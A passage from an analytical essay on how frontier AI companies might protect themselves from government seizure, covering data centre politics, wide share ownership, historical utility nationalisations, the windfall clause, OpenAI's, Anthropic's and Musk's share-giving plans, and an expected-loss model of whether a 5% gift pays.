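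The best example of the danger comes from export enforcement. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling chips to China. According to the New York Times, the department handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers got in touch. The Commerce Department says it followed the proper procedure, and the order of events does not prove that the lawyers caused the transfer. The department placed restrictions on Megaspeed only in November 2026, after the story became public.

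The companies and their allies say they do not oppose regulation. Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework, and Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, calls this lip service from people who pay to defeat the candidates who would regulate them. OpenAI is right that Brockman gave his own money, but this is not very reassuring, because he also signed Trump's safety accord for the company, and his own staff treated the donation as the company's problem.

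Anthropic can answer that its political spending supports more oversight. Colin McGlynn of the campaign group Demand Progress Action told The New Republic that he would prefer that none of these super PACs existed, but was glad that some of the money favoured regulation. Even so, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules it supports, because a law requiring what it already does would cost its rivals more. Legislators who owe their seats partly to Anthropic may also hesitate to question it. A company could reduce both concerns by publishing the exact text of the rules it wants, disclosing every political payment (including those to non-profits) and staying out of contests between candidates.

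Companies that help block legislation may also expose themselves to worse treatment. Officials improvised the June restrictions on Anthropic partly because no law set out how to judge whether a model was dangerous or how its maker could appeal. Guggenheim reported a month later that an independent regulator could become attractive to large AI companies that wanted clear rules instead of improvised ones. A statute with published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal would restrict the companies in ordinary years, but would also give angry or frightened officials a lawful alternative to taking control.

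## Spreading sites and shares

Data centres are the part of the AI business most like an arms factory, because they bring money and jobs to particular places. AI companies' military contracts create few local jobs. AI companies have also begun to sell shares to the public. American telephone and electricity companies did the same a century ago, partly because they feared state ownership.

### Where the data centres are

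Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction from satellite images and permits, covers 99 large AI data centres. Texas has 15 of them, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. The table shows some of the main sites that frontier AI companies own, rent or have announced. Most of the locations come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), The Decoder's *OpenAI promises AI data centers won't raise local electricity prices* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* (2026).

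| Company | States | Examples, with owner or developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Michigan, New Mexico, Ohio, Texas, Wisconsin | Abilene, Texas (Oracle); Shackelford County, Texas (Vantage) |
| Anthropic | Indiana, Louisiana, New York, Tennessee, Texas, West Virginia | New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon); River Bend, Louisiana (Hut 8) |
| Meta | Louisiana, Ohio | New Albany, Ohio (Meta) |
| Google | Iowa, Oklahoma | Pryor, Oklahoma (Google) |
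| SpaceX | Tennessee | Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceX), which Anthropic also uses |

These sites are in 12 states, while the F-35 fighter has suppliers in 49. Google and Meta have older data centres in other states, but the newest projects are so large that a few places will hold much of the industry's computing. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The largest site now running, Colossus 2, draws about 1.2 gigawatts.

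### Jobs per billion dollars

Concentration would help the companies if each site were a major local employer, since members of Congress fight hardest for military spending when their districts depend on it. But data centres need few staff once they open. Anthropic (2025) expected a $50 billion programme in Texas and New York to create about 800 permanent jobs, or 16 per billion dollars, and 2,400 construction jobs. Meta promised 500 permanent jobs for $10 billion, or 50 per billion, and up to 5,000 construction jobs when it announced its Hyperion site in Louisiana in December 2024.

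About 1,300 people are working around the clock to build a data centre for Anthropic at River Bend, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). The centre opens next year, and most of them will then need other work. An aircraft factory keeps its workers for longer and usually hires more as production increases.

The F-35's claimed 290,000 jobs and $72 billion of yearly economic value work out at about 4,000 jobs per billion dollars. William Hartung, a critic of the F-35, would halve the job figure, which leaves 2,000 per billion. But those jobs depend on new spending every year, whereas a company builds a data centre once. If Anthropic's construction jobs last two years and its permanent jobs fifteen, $50 billion pays for 16,800 years of work, or about 340 per billion. On these assumptions, the F-35 provides about six times as much work for the money, even with the halved figure.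 The gap is probably smaller, because the F-35 figure counts suppliers' jobs and Anthropic's does not. However, some of the suppliers' jobs for an AI data centre are abroad, because much of its cost goes on chips and Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones.

An average congressional district has about 760,000 people. Even if all 800 of Anthropic's permanent jobs were in one district, they would make up roughly 0.2% of its employment. A site that transforms a small rural county's finances can therefore still matter little to the county's representative in Washington.

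### Opposition and electricity bills

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 76% of voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll said they would oppose a data centre in their community. In the same poll, 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports majorities against local data centres in every Senate battleground, in cities, suburbs and rural areas alike.

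Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. Opponents most often cited the environment, followed by effects on daily life, such as noise.

By 4 November 2026, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). Eleven Ohio municipalities voted for outright bans. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that more than 500 local governments had approved pauses or bans before the election. New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause on new data centres when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an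 order in July, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*.

Many of these measures are weaker than they sound. TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026) reports that recent pauses in Arizona and North Carolina spared projects already under construction. Guilford County in North Carolina was considering a pause although nobody had applied to build a data center there. Developers have also sued, and several local governments have withdrawn or replaced their pauses.

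Electricity bills are a large part of the argument. By early 2026, prices in regions with many data centres had risen 12% to 16% faster than the national average, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* (2026). Other causes, such as repairs to ageing power lines, explain part of the increase, but voters can object to higher bills whatever the cause. In November 2025, Georgia voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's electricity prices. Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that the state's main power company had raised its charges six times in two years.

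Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay their data centres' electricity costs so that residents do not. Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* that OpenAI has also considered renaming its data centres. The promise on electricity costs should do more good than a new name, especially if state regulators write that promise into binding tariffs.

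Data centres still cause pollution when AI companies pay for the power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's US sites will get 87% of their electricity from gas and 11% from coal in 2028. They could emit about 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, slightly more than all of California's power stations emitted in 2024.

### When a site earns a defender

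The large number of data centres in Texas did not secure the industry's political support there. The state's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025. In 2026, as opposition grew, he said the state would stop issuing permits. In November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a full pause. In Ohio, the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee wrote in a memo that data centres were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Senator Jon Husted, who had voted for tax breaks for their developers, lost his seat. Both men were running in a very bad year for Republicans, but other politicians will remember the memo.

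The industry still has defenders. In April, North Carolina Republican state legislators David Willis and Jeff McNeely argued that blocking data centres would send jobs and tax revenue to Virginia or Georgia, as Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* reports. CBS polling earlier in the year found that more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it.

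A site is most likely to gain defenders when it is already running, pays taxes that visibly fund schools or roads, and brings its own power. Opposition is most likely when the site is only a proposal, when local bills are rising, or when the state has exempted the developer from the taxes that were supposed to be the benefit. Companies negotiate hard for tax breaks, but may therefore lose political support worth more to them than the money they save.

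The arms makers had an advantage here because a subcontract for aircraft parts usually goes to an existing factory, so the neighbours get work without a new building or a higher electricity bill. AI companies could gain some of this advantage by buying equipment from American factories. Anthropic has already committed $3.4 billion to gas generators, according to the Better Data Center Project. Workers who make generators, transformers and cooling equipment would have reason to support the industry without living next to a data centre.

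People can strongly support a local data centre without supporting the AI company that uses it. When OpenAI and Oracle dropped an expansion at Abilene, Meta was reportedly interested in leasing the space, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. The taxes and technicians' jobs would have been much the same under either tenant. They would probably also continue if the government took over the tenant, so local support for the data centre gives the AI company's shareholders little protection.

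### Buildings weaken the company's hand

Data centres are also sunk investments, which weaken a company's bargaining position with the government, according to the theory of the obsolescing bargain. Renting shifts part of this problem to the owner. The Australian investor Macquarie and GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds, will own a group of new American data centres that Anthropic rents, as Dina reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (2026).

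A long lease can bind a company almost as firmly as ownership. Anthropic's infrastructure commitments run to 2045, and it must meet many of them whatever the demand for its models. Much of the money is for chips that Anthropic will control, in buildings made to its specifications. It hopes this will be cheaper than renting computers from Google, Amazon and SpaceX. But the plan also gives it more assets that a government could take, and some payments are due before the computers start working.

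Local opposition could also increase the risk of expropriation. If pauses make new data centres hard to build, computing capacity becomes scarcer, and a government that urgently wanted it would have more reason to take it from a company.

### Selling shares to the customers

In the early twentieth century, many Americans were angry with the private monopolies that ran their gas, electricity and telephones, and some wanted public ownership. Utility executives responded by selling shares directly to customers. According to the historian Daniel Robert, they required employees to sell the shares to friends, family and customers, which reached many people who would never have opened a brokerage account. Customers who received dividends might then vote against public ownership.

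The US government had already taken control of the telephone company AT&T's network once before the company's largest share campaign. Britain had taken over its last large private telephone company in 1912, and American support for doing the same was growing, according to a book review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013). On 1 August 1918 the US Post Office took control of the country's telephones and telegraphs as a war measure. *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010), a post on the blog purple motes, finds no specific wartime need that clearly justified taking the telephones. The war seems to have given officials who already favoured public ownership an opportunity to try it.

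*Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a paper written during the takeover, valued AT&T's network at about $1.2 billion and expected the purchase cost to be the public's main objection to keeping it. Instead of buying the network, the government left AT&T's managers in charge and paid the owners for its use. The Post Office then became unpopular by raising long-distance rates and adding a charge for new connections, and the companies got their networks back at the end of July 1919.

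Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, draw two lessons from the government's decision to give the telephone system back. A war can justify extraordinary measures only for a limited time, and governments struggle to run industries with fast-changing technology and a need for a lot of new capital. Both problems would be at least as serious at OpenAI or Anthropic. The historians John and Laborie add that the Army Signal Corps' wartime telephone project, for which AT&T got much of the credit, made government ownership look less necessary.

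AT&T's shareholders are a weaker explanation, because the company only set up Bell Telephone Securities, its subsidiary for selling shares widely, in 1921. Wide share ownership may have helped to keep public ownership off the agenda later. According to a 1930s advertisement in The Sooner Magazine, a University of Oklahoma publication, AT&T had more than 650,000 shareholders, including a miner in Nevada and a teacher in California. Over half were women, and nobody owned as much as 1% of the company.

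Customers and workers paid part of the cost of keeping these shareholders happy. During the Depression, AT&T cut its employees' hours and refused to lower its rates, but maintained its dividend of $9 a share. In *Shareholders as PR Tools*, Russell argues that AT&T did this because the shareholders were valuable for its public relations.

### The electricity companies' break-up

The electricity companies also had many small shareholders, but Congress still broke up the groups that controlled them. By the 1920s a few holding companies, which existed to own other companies' shares, controlled most of the country's private electricity suppliers. Samuel Insull's group, which had sold shares to many of its own customers, collapsed in 1932 and wiped out the savings of hundreds of thousands of people.

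In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to abolish most of the holding companies. The companies urged shareholders to protest, and Washington received a flood of letters and telegrams. A Senate investigation led by Hugo Black found that company agents had faked many of the telegrams.

The campaign won a concession. The House rejected the strictest version of the bill, and the final Public Utility Holding Company Act let some groups keep more than one electricity system. But regulators could still break up the rest, and did so over the next twenty years. Shareholders generally received shares in the separate companies, most of which remained in private hands.

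Insull's failure had given many small investors reason to blame the holding companies, which weakened any appeal to those investors' loyalty. The break-up also left them with something of value, so it threatened them much less than nationalisation without payment would have. Widespread shareholding may protect owners better against an uncompensated taking than against reorganisation or strict regulation. AT&T was broken up in the 1980s despite having about three million shareholders.

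### Who owns AI shares now

Small investors received about 15% of the shares in Anthropic's listing, according to Hughes in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX*. Those shares were worth about $12 billion at the offer price and made up roughly 1% of the company. More than 360,000 people asked for shares through the Robinhood trading app, and each received at least one. Most of the rest of the offer went to long-term investment funds and sovereign wealth funds. OpenAI is still private but has been working with banks to raise money from individuals, according to Nairametrics (2026).

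Anthropic's ownership looks very different from AT&T's, because each of Anthropic's seven co-founders is worth more than $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, but people who object to large fortunes can point to theirs today.

Index funds, which buy every company on a list, will spread the ownership further. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026) reports that this should bring more than $12 billion of purchases. Funds worth over $800 billion follow the index, so a saver with $10,000 in one would own about $150 of Anthropic. If the government took half the company without paying, the saver would lose $75. Many savers would accept that loss in return for a yearly dividend of even $100.

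The same saver would have much more to lose from the Sanders bill, which would also take half of Nvidia and half of the AI businesses of Alphabet and other companies that make up far more of the index. Index funds therefore give the industry some protection against a sweeping measure, but hardly any to a company the government singles out. Pension funds may be stronger allies than individual savers, because their trustees have a legal duty to protect members' money and can afford to sue.

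Selling shares widely also shifts more of the risk to small investors. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of listing. If AI shares collapsed, millions of savers might press for a publicly funded rescue. The Insull case suggests they might equally demand that Congress punish the managers.

### Foreign investors as protection

Foreign governments own part of several frontier AI companies. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, among OpenAI's investors, and a group from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest funding round. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state, put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026 and should receive SpaceX shares through xAI's merger with SpaceX. GIC has a large stake in Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s listing draws massive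 interest from S’pore retail investors* (2026).

Such investors could complain directly to the White House, and a president who wanted their oil, bases or money might listen. Kennecott's allies helped it get paid in Chile in a similar way. GIC may also have a legal remedy that American shareholders lack, because a 2004 trade agreement lets Singaporean investors take expropriation claims against the United States to an international tribunal. The US government would surely invoke the agreement's exception for essential security. The United States has no investment treaty with Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

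However, foreign ownership gives officials a security reason to intervene. Federal law already lets the government review foreign investments. A large Gulf shareholding would also make it easier to argue that the state should hold a golden share. Foreign investors probably improve the chance of compensation slightly but make government control more likely.

### Moving abroad

A company that fears expropriation by its own government might try to move abroad. AI companies already look for computing capacity in other countries. Anthropic has commitments to buy renewable power in Norway and Canada, but OpenAI has paused a project in Britain because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

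A company that uses a foreign data centre is still subject to American law. Sending model weights abroad is an export, so the Commerce Department could require a licence for it, as it did for foreigners' use of two Anthropic models in June 2026. American export rules also cover advanced chips, even those made in Taiwan, so a company that moved without permission could struggle to get new ones.

The rules are tightening. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. That rule does not affect an American company serving ordinary customers from Norway, but it shows that officials now watch who uses chips overseas. Days after the election, President Trump also threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

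Moving the headquarters would not solve the problem either. For tax purposes, US law generally treats a company that reincorporates abroad as American if its old shareholders still own at least 80% of it. Much of the staff would still live in California, and American citizens remain subject to many export rules wherever they work.

The new host country could also seize the company's property. A company that built a large data centre in the Gulf would be in the position Vernon described. Canada or Norway would be safer, but neither could quickly supply enough computers to replace the American sites.

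A company can still use the option of building elsewhere in bargaining. American states compete for data centres, so it can refuse to build where the terms are bad. The threat is much weaker against the federal government, which controls the exports needed to build abroad. Sending the newest weights abroad without permission would probably provoke the seizure the company was trying to avoid, since officials would have an urgent security reason to act and little time to try anything milder.

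## Giving the public a share before it is taken

An AI company that cannot move beyond its government's reach can try to give that government less reason to seize it, for instance by voluntarily sharing some of its gains. Researchers at Oxford designed a scheme for this before AI companies had much to share. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk each suggested or promised something similar.

### The windfall clause

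*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The payment depends on the company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of annual world economic output. Each suggested rate applies only to the profit within its band, as with income tax.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
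|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is about $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

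World output is roughly $120 trillion, so payments would begin at a yearly profit of about $120 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing. Alphabet's net profit of $200.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026 would already put it in the second band, but it would owe only about $800 million, or roughly 14 hours of revenue. The 20% rate would start at a yearly profit of $1.2 trillion, which no company has come near. The clause would therefore do little to satisfy people who object to the fortunes AI shareholders have already made.

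The clause is meant to apply only to extreme profits so that companies can afford to sign it early. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, and they can easily defend a promise that will probably never cost anything. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, compares the promise to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay at the time because investors had recently valued the whole company at $100 million. The paper puts the expected cost of signing at about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year. Investors now think such profits are much more likely than they did in 2019, so the promise has become more expensive to make.

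In principle, the clause would let an AI company credibly promise to pay more in a boom, which the oil company in the seizure model could not do. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that governments may be less likely to expropriate a company that has signed, because people who expect to benefit would object. They think this would work particularly well against foreign governments, since other countries expecting a share would object too.

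They offer no evidence for this, and the argument is weaker for American AI companies, because the government most likely to expropriate them is their own. A fund that spends much of its money abroad would do more good per dollar but give American voters less reason to defend the company.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

The promise is easy to make because the payment is unlikely, but a company that does earn the windfall will have a very strong reason to get out of paying. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a 2020 critique, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike imagined a company earning $11 trillion a year and thought it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. Under the suggested bands the company would owe about $2 trillion, so that is the most it would be worth spending. That is still vastly more than the people drafting the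 contract would have, since their budget might be $10 million. One reader replied that spending on lawyers has diminishing returns, which is probably true, though a company with that much money could also lobby to change the law.

John Bridge, a law student, found a more specific weakness in English law. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* explains that a company about to make a windfall could keep its promise and pay about 10% of the profits for certain, or break it and face some chance of paying that much plus legal fees. Breaking the promise would be cheaper unless the company was almost sure to lose in court.

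The company would have a fair chance of winning, because English courts ignore losses that look like "remote speculation", and a judge might see a claim to 1% of world output that way. The company could also sell its technology to a buyer that had never signed, just before the profits arrived. American law gives the recipients somewhat more help. Bridge notes in *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* that American law generally requires both sides of a contract to act in good faith. It can also enforce a promise of a gift if someone has relied on the promise and lost out as a result.

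O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged the problem and concluded that the clause probably cannot stop a company that sets out to break it. Their partial answer is the 1% band, because small payments in ordinary years would get the company used to paying and make it harder for it to argue later that it never meant the promise seriously.

Bridge recommends that companies promise shares instead of a part of future profits. Courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that has no substitute, and English courts treat some kinds of shares that way. Companies could also transfer shares before they make a profit, which would let the public gain now from the rise in the companies' value.

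### OpenAI's proposals

In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper of policy ideas that included a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth by investing in AI companies and in other companies that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to the public. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI does not commit any shares. It offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credit for using its models, and received more than 400 responses. By August it had chosen 14 projects run by independent organisations, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

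The paper left policymakers and AI companies to decide where the fund's money would come from. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size pay the fund 2.5% of their market value every year in shares. If they paid in new shares, the fund would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27. Altman's idea would therefore eventually give the fund the same share as the Sanders bill, but investors would have much longer to adjust.

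OpenAI discussed a much smaller offer with the government. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had proposed a government-backed fund holding 5% of each leading American AI company, including Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* puts OpenAI's part at $42.6 billion, based on its March valuation. At the November valuation it would be $62.5 billion. Altman had first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* reports that he had discussed the plan with President Trump and two cabinet members, and that OpenAI declined to comment on the Financial Times report. Congress would probably have to approve the plan.

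If OpenAI and Anthropic both gave 5% and the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, every American would receive about $21 a year. That is too little to compensate anyone for a lost job.

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, already owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $325 billion in November. In March the foundation announced plans to invest $1 billion over a year in areas such as medical research and the effects of AI on jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock*. That is 0.3% of the stake's value. US law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, which for a stake of this size would be over $16 billion. The foundation would have to sell shares to pay out that much, but the public has so far received very little from a holding that exists for its benefit.

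### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. The stake would have been worth about $75 billion at Anthropic's valuation on the first day of trading and $83 billion on 4 December. The fund may give to non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, but may not use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

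The fund may also receive another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, report that Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline and that its board will decide on each addition. If the baseline were $1 trillion and the company grew to $1.5 trillion, the fund's stake would rise from 5%, worth $50 billion, to 7%, worth $105 billion. The $55 billion increase would be 11% of the company's $500 billion gain. This works like a windfall clause based on share value instead of profits, and it would begin to share gains far earlier.

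But the fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic's shareholders will still indirectly own the shares it holds. They give something up only when the fund sells shares or gives them away, and nobody outside Anthropic can require it to do so. Unlike a foundation, a limited liability company does not have to distribute 5% of its assets a year, and it can disclose less. It also gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, so the arrangement costs taxpayers nothing before then. If the government took over Anthropic, it would acquire the fund as well.

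Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good once other commitments are included. The co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares accounts for about 8%, and the fund accounts for 5%. The remaining 7% or so would come from employees' pledges and the company's matching of them. About half of the employees take part, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price* (2026). Outsiders cannot check how much of the total the owners have already given away irrevocably.

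### Musk's shares for children

Elon Musk replied on X, his social network, to Anthropic's announcement and recommended that the company give the shares "directly to the public". The next day he promised to give one of his SpaceX shares to every child in America in 2027, and said this would be "the first of many". With about 73 million children and a share price of around $146, the gift would be worth nearly $11 billion, or about 1% of his SpaceX holding. The shares would come from Musk, not SpaceX, so other shareholders would pay nothing.

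Elon Musk did not say which children would qualify for the SpaceX shares he pledged or how they would receive them. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Pledges a SpaceX Share to Every Kid in America* suggests one possible route, the Trump Accounts, which are federal investment accounts for children that can accept donated stock. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had used them in July for a gift of one share each to more than 2 million children aged 11 to 17 in poorer areas. Musk cannot sell or trade most of his own shares until June 2027 because of restrictions that followed SpaceX's stock-market listing, according to The Western Journal's *Elon Musk Announces Plan to Distribute a Financial Gift* (2026).

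The three plans compare as follows.

| | OpenAI's reported proposal | Anthropic's fund | Musk's pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5%, worth $62.5 billion in November 2026 | 5%, worth $83 billion in December 2026, with possible additions | About $11 billion |
| Who would control the shares | A government-backed fund | Anthropic | The children's accounts or guardians |
| Who would benefit | American citizens | Non-profits and groups that Anthropic chooses | American children |
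| What binds the giver | Nothing; the plan probably needs an act of Congress | Little that is public; stockholders must approve, and the board decides on additions | Nothing beyond a social media post |

OpenAI's plan would be the hardest to reverse once Congress had acted, but OpenAI made it depend on the government, which would have to set up the fund, and on rivals, which would be expected to contribute. Anthropic can act alone and keeps the most control afterwards. Musk can change his mind until he gives his shares away, but he would then lose control of them because each child would own a share outright.

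### Whether the companies are buying goodwill cheaply

The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure", according to the Associated Press. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said the announcement was more an intention to do things later "than an act now". Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but wanted to see evidence of what the fund does. He also warned Anthropic against the arrogance of earlier technology donors who assumed business success would make them wise givers.

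These criticisms are fair for now. If Anthropic really gave away $83 billion, the goodwill would be expensive. But the company has received the publicity before giving the money away, and it made the announcement while preparing to sell shares to the public. It has promised to publish more about how the fund will work and a report on its progress. Outsiders will be able to judge the fund better by its first year's payments than by the size of the stake.

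Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, calls OpenAI's paper marketing dressed as policy. OpenAI had helped to defeat a California bill, SB 1047, that contained several measures like those it now recommends, such as outside audits and incident reports. OpenAI may have opposed the bill because it wanted federal rules or disliked the details. Salvaggio also argues that a public wealth fund would in effect put every citizen into an AI mutual fund and tie social programmes to the industry's success. Voters whose payments depended on AI shares might then oppose safety rules that would reduce those payments. The companies would gain from that opposition even if the fund paid people only a few dollars a year.

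### Evidence from Russia and Ukraine

Nobody has measured whether gifts protect AI companies from seizure. The closest evidence comes from countries where owners feared for their property, most of them with much weaker courts than America's.

In February 2005 the political scientist Timothy Frye surveyed 660 Russian businesspeople. Many large Russian fortunes dated from the 1990s, when the state had sold factories and oil fields in ways that most Russians thought crooked. Frye's survey experiments, published in 2006, described hypothetical companies and varied details such as whether the owner had acquired the business legally and whether the owner had done anything for the region. Respondents thought an owner's rights more legitimate if the owner had provided public goods, but doing so did not make up for an illegal privatisation.

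That finding measures what businesspeople thought, not what officials did, and the two can differ. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos, set up a large charity in 2001 and was one of Russia's most prominent donors. The government still arrested him in 2003, and the following year it sold Yukos's main production business, which the state oil company soon acquired. Khodorkovsky had also funded opposition parties, so his political activity may have mattered more to the government than his charity.

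For AI companies, the nearest equivalent of a tainted privatisation is their use of people's writing and code without consent. If Frye's result carries over, a general gift to the public would improve the companies' reputation but not settle that grievance. Paying the writers and programmers would address it more directly.

Stanislav Markus, a political economist, used case studies and a survey of about 500 firms to study how companies in Russia and Ukraine defended their property against seizure by officials and rivals. Companies that had built alliances with their workers, local residents or foreign partners were better able to protect themselves, even though the state could not be trusted to enforce the law. These allies could strike, protest or bring in a foreign government, which made a seizure riskier. Well-protected companies may have found it easier to attract allies, so the survey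 alone cannot show that the alliances protected them.

Markus's explanation depends on the allies expecting to lose something if the owners did. A hospital that receives grants from Anthropic becomes such an ally only if it expects the grants to stop after a seizure. Musk's plan would create tens of millions of small shareholders, but a child with one share worth $146 would lose only $73 if the government took half the company without paying. Employees with large holdings are much more likely to defend the owners. Of the three plans, Anthropic's fund has the best chance of creating strong allies, if it makes regular payments to people who know where the money comes from.

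### Chinese companies after the 2020 crackdown

In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant, the payments company linked to the online retailer Alibaba, and began a campaign against large technology companies. The companies responded with large gifts. Tencent, which makes games and the WeChat messaging app, set aside 50 billion yuan for social projects in April 2021. It doubled the sum in August, days after President Xi Jinping called for "common prosperity". Alibaba, which had paid a fine of 18.2 billion yuan that spring, promised 100 billion yuan (about $15.5 billion) by 2025, roughly two-thirds of a year's profit.

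The gifts did not bring quick relief. In June 2021 Wang Xing, the founder of the delivery company Meituan, gave shares worth about $2.3 billion to his own charitable foundation, and in October regulators fined Meituan 3.4 billion yuan. The government approved no new video games for more than eight months from July 2021, although Tencent had already made its first pledge. In 2023 Ant paid a fine of about 7 billion yuan. The pressure eased mainly as the economy weakened and officials wanted the companies to invest and hire again.

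The state did not nationalise Alibaba, Tencent or Meituan. The gifts may have protected them, but the Chinese government had little need to own companies it could already fine, restrict and direct. It took very small stakes where it wanted more influence. In 2021 a state-backed investor acquired 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and got a seat on its board.

These companies gave after the state had shown what it could do to them, so the gifts looked more like penalties than generosity. American companies also made their offers under pressure. The Financial Times reported OpenAI's proposal shortly after the export restrictions on Anthropic's models and the limited release of GPT-5.6. An official who sees a company offer shares after a threat may conclude that threats work.

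### When a 5 per cent gift pays

Suppose that the danger is a taking of half the company without payment, the share in the Sanders bill, and that owners care only about money. By the expected-loss formula, a probability p of such a taking costs them p ÷ 2 of the company's value. If they give away 5%, they are certain to lose that, and still lose half of the remaining 95% if the seizure happens anyway. Writing q for the probability of a seizure after the gift, the gift pays if

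0.95 × (1 − q ÷ 2) > 1 − p ÷ 2

If the gift removes the risk, so that q is zero, the owners gain from it only if p was above 10%. If p was 30%, they could expect to keep 85% of the company's value without the gift. To do better with the gift, they need q to be below about 21%.

| Chance of seizure without the gift | The gift must reduce it to less than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 21.1% |
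| 50% | 42.1% |

Gifts of 5% therefore have to prevent roughly one seizure for every ten to thirteen companies that make them. The evidence from Russia and China suggests that this is unlikely.

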